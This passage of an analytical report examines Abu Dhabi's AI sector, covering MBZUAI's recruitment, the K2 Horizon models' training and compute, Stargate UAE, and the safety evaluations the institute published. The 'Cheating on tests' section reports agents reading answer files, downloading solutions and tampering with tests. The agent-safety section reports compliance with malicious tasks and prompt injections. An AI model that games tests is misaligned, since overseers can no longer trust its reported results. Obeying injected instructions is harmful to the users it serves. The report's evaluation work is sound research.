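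The university is therefore recruiting strong academics from abroad, many of them in fields that have little to do with frontier models. This is consistent with Xing's stated aim, reported by Semafor, of training people for the local economy rather than producing large numbers of academics.

The university has given several figures for how many graduates stay in the UAE.

| Source | Graduates counted | Share staying in the UAE | What counts as staying |
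|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly, when the university was four years old | 111 | 90% | Work or further study |
| Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025 | 316 | 80% | Includes PhD study as well as work |
| EnterpriseAM, summarising Bloomberg | Not given | 70% | Not given |
| MBZUAI's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026) | Not given | Nearly 80% | Employment within the first year |

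These figures don't show a trend, because the definitions change. A master's student who stays for a doctorate counts in the first two rows and perhaps not in the last. None of them measures how many graduates are still in the country after five years, which would be a much better test of Brady's hope.

They still suggest that the university keeps many foreigners in the country for a time. The class of 2026 had 140 graduates, 30 of them Emirati. If 80% of the class stayed, including every Emirati, about three-quarters of the foreign graduates would have stayed. Some graduates went to the state oil company ADNOC and to Presight, a data-analytics company in the G42 group, while others left for Meta, Tesla and research posts at American universities. Only 11 of the 140 had PhDs, the usual qualification for a research scientist. At that rate the university will take many years to train enough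 people to staff a frontier laboratory.

More than 40 of the new doctoral students in August 2026 had done their master's degrees at the university. Dezhen Song, a vice-provost, called this the clearest signal about its research environment because the students "had every other option available", according to MBZUAI (2026). That is surely true of some, but a student from Kazakhstan or China who faces a doubtful American visa application has fewer options, and a full scholarship is a strong reason to stay at any university.

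Abu Dhabi also sends people abroad and trains people who already have jobs. The university chose an Emirati, Mohamed Almarei, as the first holder of a fellowship that will take him to Oxford (Christou, 2026, *MBZUAI fellowship puts Emiratis at forefront of AI research*). Employees of ADNOC and the satellite company Space42 were among the first students on the applied programme (The National, 2026, *MBZUAI trains Emirati engineers to use AI in satellite technology*). These schemes build a local workforce that would remain if foreign recruits left.

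Broader measures of migration are less informative about AI. *Arab Spring's Impact on Science through the Lens of Scholarly Attention* (2025) tracked researchers in all fields through changes in the institutions named on their papers in Scopus, a database of academic publications. It found that an average of 258 scientists a year had moved from Egyptian institutions to Saudi ones since the uprisings of 2011. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were among the ten destinations where migration from the countries studied had grown most. The method is particularly weak in the Gulf because a professor who adds a Gulf university to a paper can be counted as a migrant without having moved. Nearly half of MBZUAI's recent appointments are of the kind that could cause this error.

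Stanford University's AI Index has placed the UAE among the countries with the highest net inflow of people with AI skills relative to their number of LinkedIn members. This figure would include engineers at banks and consultancies, so it shows a growing market for AI work, of which research is a small part.

### KAUST and TII as employers

Saudi Arabia tried a similar approach a decade earlier. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) opened near Jeddah in 2009 as a graduate research university with lavish royal funding and a mostly foreign faculty. It covers science and engineering generally, and AI is one of its strengths. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) counted 519 Saudi affiliations on papers about computer processing of Arabic, compared with 463 American and 266 Egyptian. The paper attributes the Saudi lead to state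 funding, including money that goes through KAUST, but notes that its data may favour richer countries.

KAUST has also had closer scrutiny than MBZUAI over its work with Chinese institutions. In 2023 its researchers released AceGPT, an Arabic language model, with colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. That October the Financial Times reported fears inside KAUST that it could lose access to American chips because of such ties. The project itself involved few secrets, since the team had adapted Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already released, and published its method. The more serious worry was that a joint project could give researchers in China remote use of chips in KAUST's new supercomputer that they could not legally buy.

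The same question could arise at MBZUAI. One of its new resident professors, Ajay Jasra, was an associate dean at KAUST before moving to the Shenzhen university and then to Abu Dhabi. Such a career is normal for an academic and is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it shows that these institutions recruit from the same international market as American and Chinese universities. Rules about who may use particular chips are therefore likely to be fairer and more useful than suspicion based on a researcher's last employer.

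Unlike MBZUAI, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi's applied-research laboratory, has no students, so people join it for a job rather than for a degree or an academic post. Faisal Al Bannai runs its parent council. He founded DarkMatter, the spyware company that Gallagher mentioned in his letter about G42, and sits with Xiao and Al Mubarak on Abu Dhabi's AI council. Much the same small group of people leads both TII and MBZUAI.

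### Publication, safety work and speech

Publishing is the norm that researchers have brought with them most successfully. The institute asks scientists to write papers in its Sunnyvale job advert, and it releases its main models with their code and training data. Academics need publications for their careers, and a young university needs publications to attract more academics. But no export condition or public agreement requires the institute to publish, and the government that owns its intellectual property could presumably stop it from doing so.

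Ethics review is harder to assess. MBZUAI says it balances openness with international advisory boards and peer review. Peer review mostly judges whether finished work is sound, whereas an ethics board can refuse permission before a study begins. This difference matters most in biology, where Eran Segal, the dean responsible, has said the university can combine AI with data from the Emirati Genome Program, which he called unique to it. Researchers recruited from London or Stanford will be used to boards that can stop a study. In Abu Dhabi, a study would be hardest to stop if the government wanted it, because the government funds the university and appoints its trustees.

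The university does some safety research. In 2023 a group that included its provost, Timothy Baldwin, published *Do-Not-Answer*, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should refuse. Artem Shelmanov, the language-model specialist among the new professors, works on detecting when a model's output is made up, and Divya Ramesh studies accountability for decisions made with algorithms. The institute's report on its newest models, *K2-Horizon* (2026), includes tests of how they respond to harmful requests and an audit of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. This work mostly concerns the behaviour of models already built. Researchers can bring interests like these with them when they are hired, but they cannot bring a rule about when to stop training a model.

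Critics of the UAE point to its limits on speech. A 2021 law makes it a crime to spread rumours online or to damage the state's reputation. In 2015 the UAE refused entry to Andrew Ross, a New York University professor who had written about migrant labour. In 2017 a court sentenced Nasser bin Ghaith, an economist who had lectured at the Sorbonne's Abu Dhabi branch, to ten years in prison over online criticism. The following year the authorities arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student researching the country's security policy, and a court gave him a life sentence for spying. The president pardoned him within days, though officials still insisted he was a spy.

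These people worked on politics, security and labour, and most machine-learning researchers can probably spend a career in Abu Dhabi without facing such trouble. Safety researchers are more exposed than chip designers, because their field covers police use of face recognition, the censorship of chatbots and the misuse of AI by governments. A researcher who lives in the UAE has good reason to avoid these subjects. The effect would be hard to detect, because there is no public record of the papers researchers decide not to write.

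Staff in Sunnyvale and Paris have much stronger legal protection for criticizing governments than staff in Abu Dhabi, although they still work for an Emirati state university. Their immigration status can also make them cautious. A foreign scientist in California on a visa sponsored by the institute may have to leave the United States after losing the job, while a colleague in Abu Dhabi with a golden visa could stay in the UAE.

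## K2 Horizon, a model trained by an Abu Dhabi university

On 3 September 2026 MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a family of six language models. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, and can run on a phone. The largest has 375 billion and needs a server with several AI chips. In November the institute published a technical report, *K2-Horizon*, which documents the training in unusual detail, including what went wrong. The report is probably the best public evidence of what Abu Dhabi's money and recruits can produce together.

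### How the institute trained the models

The institute trained its flagship 375-billion-parameter model in three stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about 15 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Other language models generated much of the institute's pre-training data, about 10 trillion tokens. Mid-training added 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. By the end of this stage, the model could take in 512,000 tokens at once.

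For post-training, the institute made five copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to improve each at one kind of work: search, office tasks, using software tools, scientific reasoning, or following instructions. It then combined the copies' weights into one model and finally trained it on demonstrations.

Pre-training was unstable, and the loss, which measures the error in the model's predictions, kept jumping. The institute usually restarted from the latest saved copy of the model, but forty times it had to go back to an earlier one. Near the end of the first phase, it restarted from the same copy more than forty times before it got past the instability by going back to an older one. The institute's engineers now have this experience and have published an account of it, which leading laboratories rarely do.

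### Where the chips are

The institute used Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. It does not say where the chips are. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the institute's previous large model, describes servers with eight H200s each and the network between them, but names no site, country or owner. *K2-Horizon* adds only that the new models ran on servers of the same design, in a cluster shared with other work. The institute copies its finished checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to Amazon's cloud and publishes its training logs on a website run by the American company CoreWeave, but neither fact shows where the training took place.

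The cluster's unstated location matters for export control, because a cluster in Abu Dhabi would have needed a licence from BIS, while one in California or Texas would not. In either case, the university ended up with the weights. It certainly used the chips, and it may also have owned or hosted them.

The size of the earlier cluster is easier to work out. For K2-V2, the institute processed 1,200 sequences of text at each step of pre-training, with three on each eight-chip server. That implies 400 servers, or 3,200 chips, which would draw about 4.5 megawatts. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have more than a thousand times that power capacity.

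### The training compute

A common estimate of the compute in a training run is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In the forward pass, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. They then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six.

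The training compute estimate counts only the parameters active for each token. The flagship is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 192 small networks called experts, and each token passes through eight of them and one that all tokens share. About 23.6 billion of the 375 billion parameters are therefore active for a given token. Pre-training and mid-training used 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

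The same sum for the whole family gives a surprising order.

| Model (total parameters) | Active parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.9 | 5.6 | 3 × 10²² |
| 3.7 billion | 3.8 | 23.8 | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| 7 billion | 6.9 | 23.8 | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| 32 billion | 32.2 | 23.8 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 4.7 | 23.8 | 6.7 × 10²³ |
| 375 billion, mixture of experts | 23.6 | 17.0 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

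The 32-billion-parameter model took nearly twice as much compute as the flagship, because it uses all of its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. All six runs together used about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These figures are too low. The formula omits most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and this compute grows with the length of the text. Including it would raise the flagship's total by between a third and three-quarters. The estimate also leaves out post-training, abandoned stretches of the run, small-scale experiments and the generation of synthetic text. Even so, probably no single model in the family reached the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

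The flagship's estimated training compute is about a fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶. Some of those models may have used far less, as Anthropic's call for a lower regulatory threshold suggests, so the real gap could be closer to tenfold than fortyfold.

The gap does show that the institute has not demonstrated a training run on the scale that the leading laboratories can manage. At 40% of peak speed, 3,200 H200s would finish the flagship's 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks, but would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit may not last, because G42 received a licence in November 2025 for eleven times as many chips, of a faster type. If the institute could use them, it could do a run ten times as large.

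The gap in training compute is a poor guide to quality. By the same formula, K2-V2 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as K2 Horizon's flagship, but was a much weaker model. Better data and post-training can matter more than the size of the run. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the flagship solved 46.1% of tasks after the institute merged its five copies and 70.2% after the final training on demonstrations. That last stage used 330 billion tokens and about 2% as much compute as the main run. Some of the gain came from familiarity, since the demonstrations included sessions in the benchmark's terminal software.

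The formula also leaves out what the institute borrowed from other developers. For K2-V2, it had a small model from the French company Mistral write questions and answers about web pages, and had other open-source models solve mathematical problems, of which it had collected more than 250 million. A smaller laboratory can thus gain, through its training data, some of what a larger one learned with its own compute.

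### How the models compare

The institute compares the flagship with four other models whose weights anyone can download: the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Inkling. The flagship came first on two benchmarks and second on eight more. Its best result was on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, where it scored 65.3 against 59.9 for GLM-5.2. It was weakest in advanced science. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.6 against 20.9 for GLM-5.2.

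The flagship's results look less impressive beside those of Qwen3.8 27B, a small Chinese model from Alibaba. The institute's researchers include Qwen in the table for their 32-billion-parameter model but not in the flagship's. Qwen scored higher than the flagship on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (79.8 to 70.2) and on a test of customer service in banking (48.0 to 34.0), and it led on six of the nine measures that the two tables share. The flagship has fourteen times as many parameters as Qwen, which can run on a good workstation, yet it was behind, at least on practical agent work.

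The closed models in the flagship's table are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models by the time the report appeared. The institute tested some of these stronger models on its own new benchmark, in which models look for mistakes in 200 mathematics preprints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known mistakes, the best Chinese model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%, and K2 Horizon found 35.7%. The benchmark does not penalise false alarms, which favoured GPT-6 Astra because it reported far more problems per paper than the others, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it.

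On the day of its release, the flagship scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks. That was 30 points above its predecessor's score, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder tests to the index and dropped one that the best models had mastered. On 27 October it released another version, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46.

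K2 Horizon's score of 47 does not put it level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it comes from an older and easier set of tests. The change of tests also widened the gap between the best open model and the leader from 3 points to 12. K2 Horizon is a strong open model from a laboratory that was far behind a year earlier, but it is not a frontier model.

### Refusing harmful requests in chat

The institute tested the models' safety in two settings, as chatbots and as agents. The chat tests used 88 tasks from published safety benchmarks, with up to 200 prompts each. GPT-5.6 Terra graded each model's 16,458 answers.

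The flagship averaged 0.976 out of 1 on the 23 tasks that tested whether it refused plainly harmful requests. Its average over all 88 tasks was 0.901, the same as K2-V2's. K2 Horizon was less likely than K2-V2 to refuse harmless requests, scoring 0.800 on those tasks against 0.637. But it was easier to trick with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, scoring 0.918 against 0.967. It scored lower still, 0.760, on a test of requests for help with cyberattacks.

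The institute acknowledges that these scores are probably optimistic. The prompts were fixed in advance, but a real attacker who was refused would try something else.

### Refusing harmful tasks as an agent

Agent tests matter more for K2 Horizon, because the institute built it to do multi-step work with tools. The institute's researchers gave each model the same agent software, with access to a browser, files and a command line, and ran it through 311 tasks in isolated environments. Of these, 254 were malicious and 57 were harmless. In 194 of the malicious tasks the user asked directly for something harmful, and in 20 the user built up to the harmful request over several turns. In the other 40 the user's request was innocent, but a web page, file or tool result contained harmful instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

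| Share of tasks | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious tasks: full refusal | 46.9% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Direct requests: full refusal | 58.2% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| All malicious tasks: no usable help given | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Prompt injection: no usable help given | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmless tasks: completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

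K2 Horizon gave usable help in about 42% of the malicious tasks. GLM-5.2 refused only one of 57 harmless tasks, so K2 Horizon's lead in helpfulness does not excuse its compliance with malicious ones. The widest gap was on malicious work with files, where K2 Horizon refused 30% of direct requests and GLM-5.2 refused 85%. According to the institute, the problem is that K2 Horizon recognises dangerous words better than dangerous actions.

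The numbers are rough. Each model attempted each task once, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged most of them. The GLM-5.2 results came from an earlier round with the same tasks and judge. K2 Horizon differs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash by seven refusals, which could easily be chance, and from GLM-5.2 by 39, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The three rival models in this test are all Chinese, and each refused more requests than the Emirati model did. Abu Dhabi's closeness to Washington has not given its university's model stronger safeguards than those of its Chinese competitors.

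The institute concluded that people should use K2 Horizon as an agent only with restricted access to files and code and with a human approving important actions. It advised against letting any model in the family, whatever its size, work unattended. The institute cannot enforce this advice because it had released the weights two months earlier, under a licence that lets anyone run and change the models for any purpose.

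### Cheating on tests

The researchers also audited the flagship for reward hacking on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it passed 500 of 712 attempts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the full record of each pass and found that 24 (4.8%) involved cheating. Counting those as failures lowers the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

In eight cases, the agent read the expected answer from files left in the test environment. In four, it downloaded the benchmark's solution from the internet, and in two, it made the tests pass by tampering with them or exploiting a flaw in them. In the rest, it copied a published fix or worked from other files that revealed the answer. In one attempt, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was meant to recover, then found the task in a public repository, wrote "Jackpot!" in its notes and downloaded what it needed.

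This is useful work, and many developers publish nothing like it. But the audit covers one benchmark and one judge, and it examines only successful attempts, so the 4.8% would not include an agent that tried to cheat and still failed.

### What the institute did not measure

None of the tests measures dangerous capabilities. The researchers state that both safety evaluations excluded deception, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the chat tasks may include requests about weapons, but those tasks measure whether the model refuses, not how much it could help.

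The difference is especially important for a model with public weights. A company that keeps its weights private can rely partly on refusals, filters and monitoring of its users. Anyone who downloads K2 Horizon can remove its refusals with further training, after which only its underlying ability matters. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on the institute's new Arabic models, acknowledges that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. A proper test would remove the refusals first and then measure how well the model performs on the difficult steps of, say, producing a pathogen.

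The omission arguably did little harm this time. K2 Horizon is weaker at advanced science than Chinese models that anyone could already download, so it probably gave a would-be attacker little new help. That argument depends on other developers having already released more dangerous models, and it would fail if the institute caught up with them.

The choice of training data might have offered some protection, because restoring knowledge a model never learned is harder than removing a refusal. The training data for K2-V2 included a large collection of biomedical papers. The general filters the institute's researchers list for such collections removed foreign-language, very short or garbled documents, but not hazardous ones.

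### The tests about the UAE

The institute also ran four benchmarks about the UAE, with 200 questions in each, and reported them separately from the main results.

The first benchmark consists of harmful requests about Emirati targets, including government bodies, members of the royal family, non-governmental organisations and critical infrastructure. K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of them, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96%. The second contains leading questions about controversial subjects, which a model should ideally answer in a balanced way rather than refuse. K2 Horizon refused 12% of these and gave a fully neutral answer to 71%. K2-V2 had refused 29.5%, which raised its neutrality score because refusals counted as balanced. The other two benchmarks test knowledge of Emirati public figures and leaders, and Kimi K3 did best on both.

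Part of this is ordinary safety work. A request for help sabotaging a desalination plant is dangerous in any country, and a model may need local knowledge to recognise the target. A false story about a real person can also do harm, whether or not the person belongs to a ruling family. The model even scores higher on the second benchmark for discussing subjects that a more cautious developer would tell it to avoid.

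But the list of protected subjects is also a political choice. Given the UAE's limits on speech, a request that counts as political criticism elsewhere could count there as an attack on the royal family. A neutral answer may also be misleading if someone asks a leading question about a jailed critic and the criticism is well founded.

The researchers suggest that the Chinese models failed to recognise some of the prompts as harmful because they lacked regional context. The models may instead have judged some of the requests to be legitimate. Both explanations fit a difference of seven answers out of 200, and deciding between them would require reading the prompts. The inventory of the institute's releases does not list the four test sets, and the leadership questions come from a proprietary source, so the most political part of the evaluation is the hardest for outsiders to check.

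The tests are probably best described as combining a safety norm with a political one. Because the weights are public, a user who dislikes the result can test the model on any question and retrain it. Most people who use a finished chatbot will not do that, so the institute's choices still affect them.

### Open release as a norm

Most "open" models are only open-weight, meaning people can download and run them but cannot see how the developer made them. For K2 Horizon, which is fully open, the institute lists 380 checkpoints from different stages of training, 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. With these, outsiders can look for benchmark questions in the training data, trace when an unwanted behavior first appeared, and check the institute's claims about its methods.

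The release was initially incomplete. On 3 September, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, presented the data as part of the package, and the headline of Combs (2026), *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, made a similar claim. The next day the German site KIberblick pointed out that the promised training data were still missing. The November report links to the pre-training data. For the later stages of training, the institute has released the programs that generate the data instead of the data themselves, so that others can make their own version.

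The recipe is also less useful to people with few chips. A university with a few dozen H200s can study the checkpoints and retrain the small models, but it could not repeat the flagship's run in a reasonable time. Developers that already have thousands of chips, including those in China, are best placed to use the recipe.

The open release of K2 Horizon is permanent. If someone finds a dangerous ability or a serious flaw in the model, the institute can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the copies people already have or see who is using them. In their section on safety, the researchers named no test result that would have led them to withhold the weights, and American law does not restrict the release.

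Full openness seems to have been the better choice for K2 Horizon, which is behind the best open models. Independent researchers gain a great deal, and the extra risk is small because stronger models are already available. The balance would change for a model that led the field, and the institute would then need to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing anything. The institute is now open out of habit, and could remain so after openness became unsafe.

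### Jais and Falcon

Open release lets developers build on existing models, as the institute has done for Arabic. The first Jais models, from 2023, had up to 30 billion parameters. The developers trained them from scratch, then adapted Meta's Llama 2 for a further series. For Jais 3, the institute, the American chip company Cerebras and the Emirati company Inception42 continued training the finished K2 Horizon models on Arabic, so Abu Dhabi no longer depends on an American company's weights for this work. The models' average score on Arabic tests rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on their size.

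Good Arabic text was scarce. Natural web pages and literature supplied only about 19% of the data in the main adaptation stage, and translated and synthetic Arabic supplied about 38%. Jais 3 is less open than K2 Horizon because its developers have released the weights and checkpoints but only samples of the training data.

In 2023 TII released Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, that run used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than K2 Horizon's flagship used three years later. TII trained it on chips in Amazon's cloud, so an Emirati laboratory could already train a large model without importing chips. It published the weights and a sample of the training data, far less than the full record that MBZUAI now provides. Its later Falcon-H1 models were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters, and combined the standard transformer design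 with Mamba, an architecture that processes long texts more efficiently. *Jais 3* lists an Arabic version, Falcon-H1-Arabic, among the other Arabic models, so two state-funded laboratories in the same city are now building competing Arabic models.

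## Stargate UAE, the data centre being built for OpenAI

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre near an air base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. It could eventually hold the equivalent of two million H100s, whereas Abu Dhabi's laboratories have trained their models on clusters of a few thousand chips. It is named after Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that builds data centres in the United States. Its planned capacity of 1 gigawatt would be the first part of the 5-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. OpenAI was to be the first tenant, but it had not signed a lease by mid-September 2026.

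### The May 2025 agreement

Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, under a new framework between their governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce described a ten-square-mile site that would run on nuclear, solar and gas power and include a science park. American cloud companies would use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

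The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to tighten the checks on who uses the compute. The US Commerce Department also said it would convene a joint working group to ensure the project met American security standards, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

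The promise about China was partly old. The German broadcaster DW cites a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that dates the UAE's break with China on AI to 2023, when G42 said it would stop using Chinese hardware.

The promise to invest in American AI infrastructure was newer. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's "AI czar", wrote on social media that the UAE would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI presented the Abu Dhabi cluster together with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, and noted that the UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

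If Abu Dhabi keeps this promise, every gigawatt it hosts will come with another in the United States, and the campus will shift the balance of compute towards the Gulf less than its size suggests. But Abu Dhabi could easily meet the promise with money it meant to invest anyway. MGX was already an investor in the American Stargate when Sacks wrote his post. Matching the investment also doesn't increase Nvidia's output. When chips are scarce, an American site has to wait longer for each chip that goes to Abu Dhabi, whoever pays for the American building.

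### What stands on the site

The companies announced Stargate UAE a week after the presidents unveiled the campus. G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Nvidia would supply the chips. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, would provide the connections and a "zero-trust" security system, which checks every user and device, including those already inside the network.

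Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings on 9 June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. A satellite photograph from 16 November showed both partly built, with no clear sign of others. In September 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre company, said in a Bloomberg article carried by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah that it still planned to open the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter. The two buildings were complete in early December, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

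After a data centre building is completed, the operator still has to install, connect and test thousands of servers. There was no public evidence in early December that any chips were running. Epoch AI, which last updated its entry on 18 November, listed the site's current compute as zero and projected that both buildings would be operating by 1 December. It extrapolated that date because the newest photograph was a year old. It based the estimate partly on a similar Khazna data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year behind schedule.

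The partners plan to use Nvidia's GB300 systems. The research firm TrendForce, quoted by The New Arab, estimated that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the same two buildings is 253,000 H100-equivalents. The two figures agree if each GB300 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which is roughly its rated speed.

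The licence G42 received in November 2025 covered 35,000 GB300s, about a third of what the two buildings could hold. Since July 2026 G42 has been able to import chips without a licence, so its budget and Nvidia's production probably limit its imports more than BIS does.

The full gigawatt is much less certain. Epoch AI projects about 2,021,000 H100-equivalents by January 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion, while Reuters gives the cost as $30 billion. G42 would have to build eight more 100-megawatt buildings to get there. Epoch AI's figures imply that the later chips will do about 75% more work per watt than the first ones, because compute grows eightfold while power grows fivefold. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, G42 would have started all eight buildings in December 2025. The war with Iran began less than three months later, so January 2028 now looks early.

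### How long a training run would take

The time a cluster needs for a training run is

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Epoch AI rates the full cluster at 4 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ for each H100-equivalent. Training mostly uses sixteen-bit numbers, which the chips process at half that speed. If a training run achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed (40% utilisation), the 253,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase would sustain 253,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 10²⁰ FLOP a second.

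| | First phase, 200 megawatts | Full cluster, 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 2,021,000 |
| Estimated capital cost | $7.6 billion | $37.9 billion |
| FLOP per second at 40% utilisation | 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| K2 Horizon's flagship (2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 7 hours | 50 minutes |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 35 hours |
| A run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Just under 4 months | 15 days |

The institute's earlier cluster would have needed about three weeks for the K2 Horizon run. Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE would need nearly four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

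These times assume that the operator gives every chip to a single run and that nothing breaks, neither of which is likely. A company that rents a cluster this size will want to use much of it to serve customers, and the institute had to restart K2 Horizon's training dozens of times. Utilisation also tends to fall as the number of chips grows, because each chip spends longer waiting for the others. At 20% utilisation, all the times in the table would double. The figure for K2 Horizon leaves out most of the compute used for attention, and including it would lengthen the run to between nine and twelve hours. A developer that trained partly with eight-bit numbers could go faster.

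Even with a large allowance for all this, the first two buildings would be big enough for the final training run of a frontier model. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The experiments before a final run usually take more compute than the run itself, and a laboratory with sole use of the first phase could run many of those too.

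### Who could train a model there

Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips. Khazna provides the building and power. OpenAI would rent the cluster from G42, choose what to run on it, bring its own code and data, and keep the model weights. Emirati customers could use the finished models, as they already use the ones Microsoft hosts, but G42 could not train anything on the cluster until the lease ended, unless the contract set aside part of it. If all goes to plan, Abu Dhabi will therefore own one of the world's larger AI clusters but gain very little ability to build a frontier model.

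In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* reported that OpenAI had planned to take 20% of the campus but had not signed a lease, and that the deal appeared stalled. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal, but days earlier it had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

OpenAI's finances may matter as much as the drones named as the cause in that story's headline. In April OpenAI paused a similar project in Britain, citing regulation and energy costs, while limiting its spending before a stock-market listing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). According to the Bloomberg article in Al-Eqtisadiah, OpenAI has also scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the name from newer projects. The first phase of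 the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer uses the name either.

OpenAI is still interested in Abu Dhabi. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went there on 2 November to sign agreements on energy, government services and investment, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). Under the main agreement, the state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's agents across its business, with G42 as a partner. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were also discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These deals would bring OpenAI money, unlike a lease, which would commit it to years of payments.

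If OpenAI never signs, G42 could look for another American tenant or run the cluster as its own cloud service. In October 2025 it was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The May 2025 terms reserve the compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and Core42, G42's cloud company, is an obvious candidate for approval. If Core42 ran the cluster, MBZUAI could rent enough compute to train a model forty times the size of K2 Horizon in a few weeks. The project is therefore more likely to give Abu Dhabi the compute for a frontier model if the OpenAI deal fails, though Abu Dhabi would still lack the necessary methods and researchers.

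### What OpenAI has said about training, weights and Emirati use

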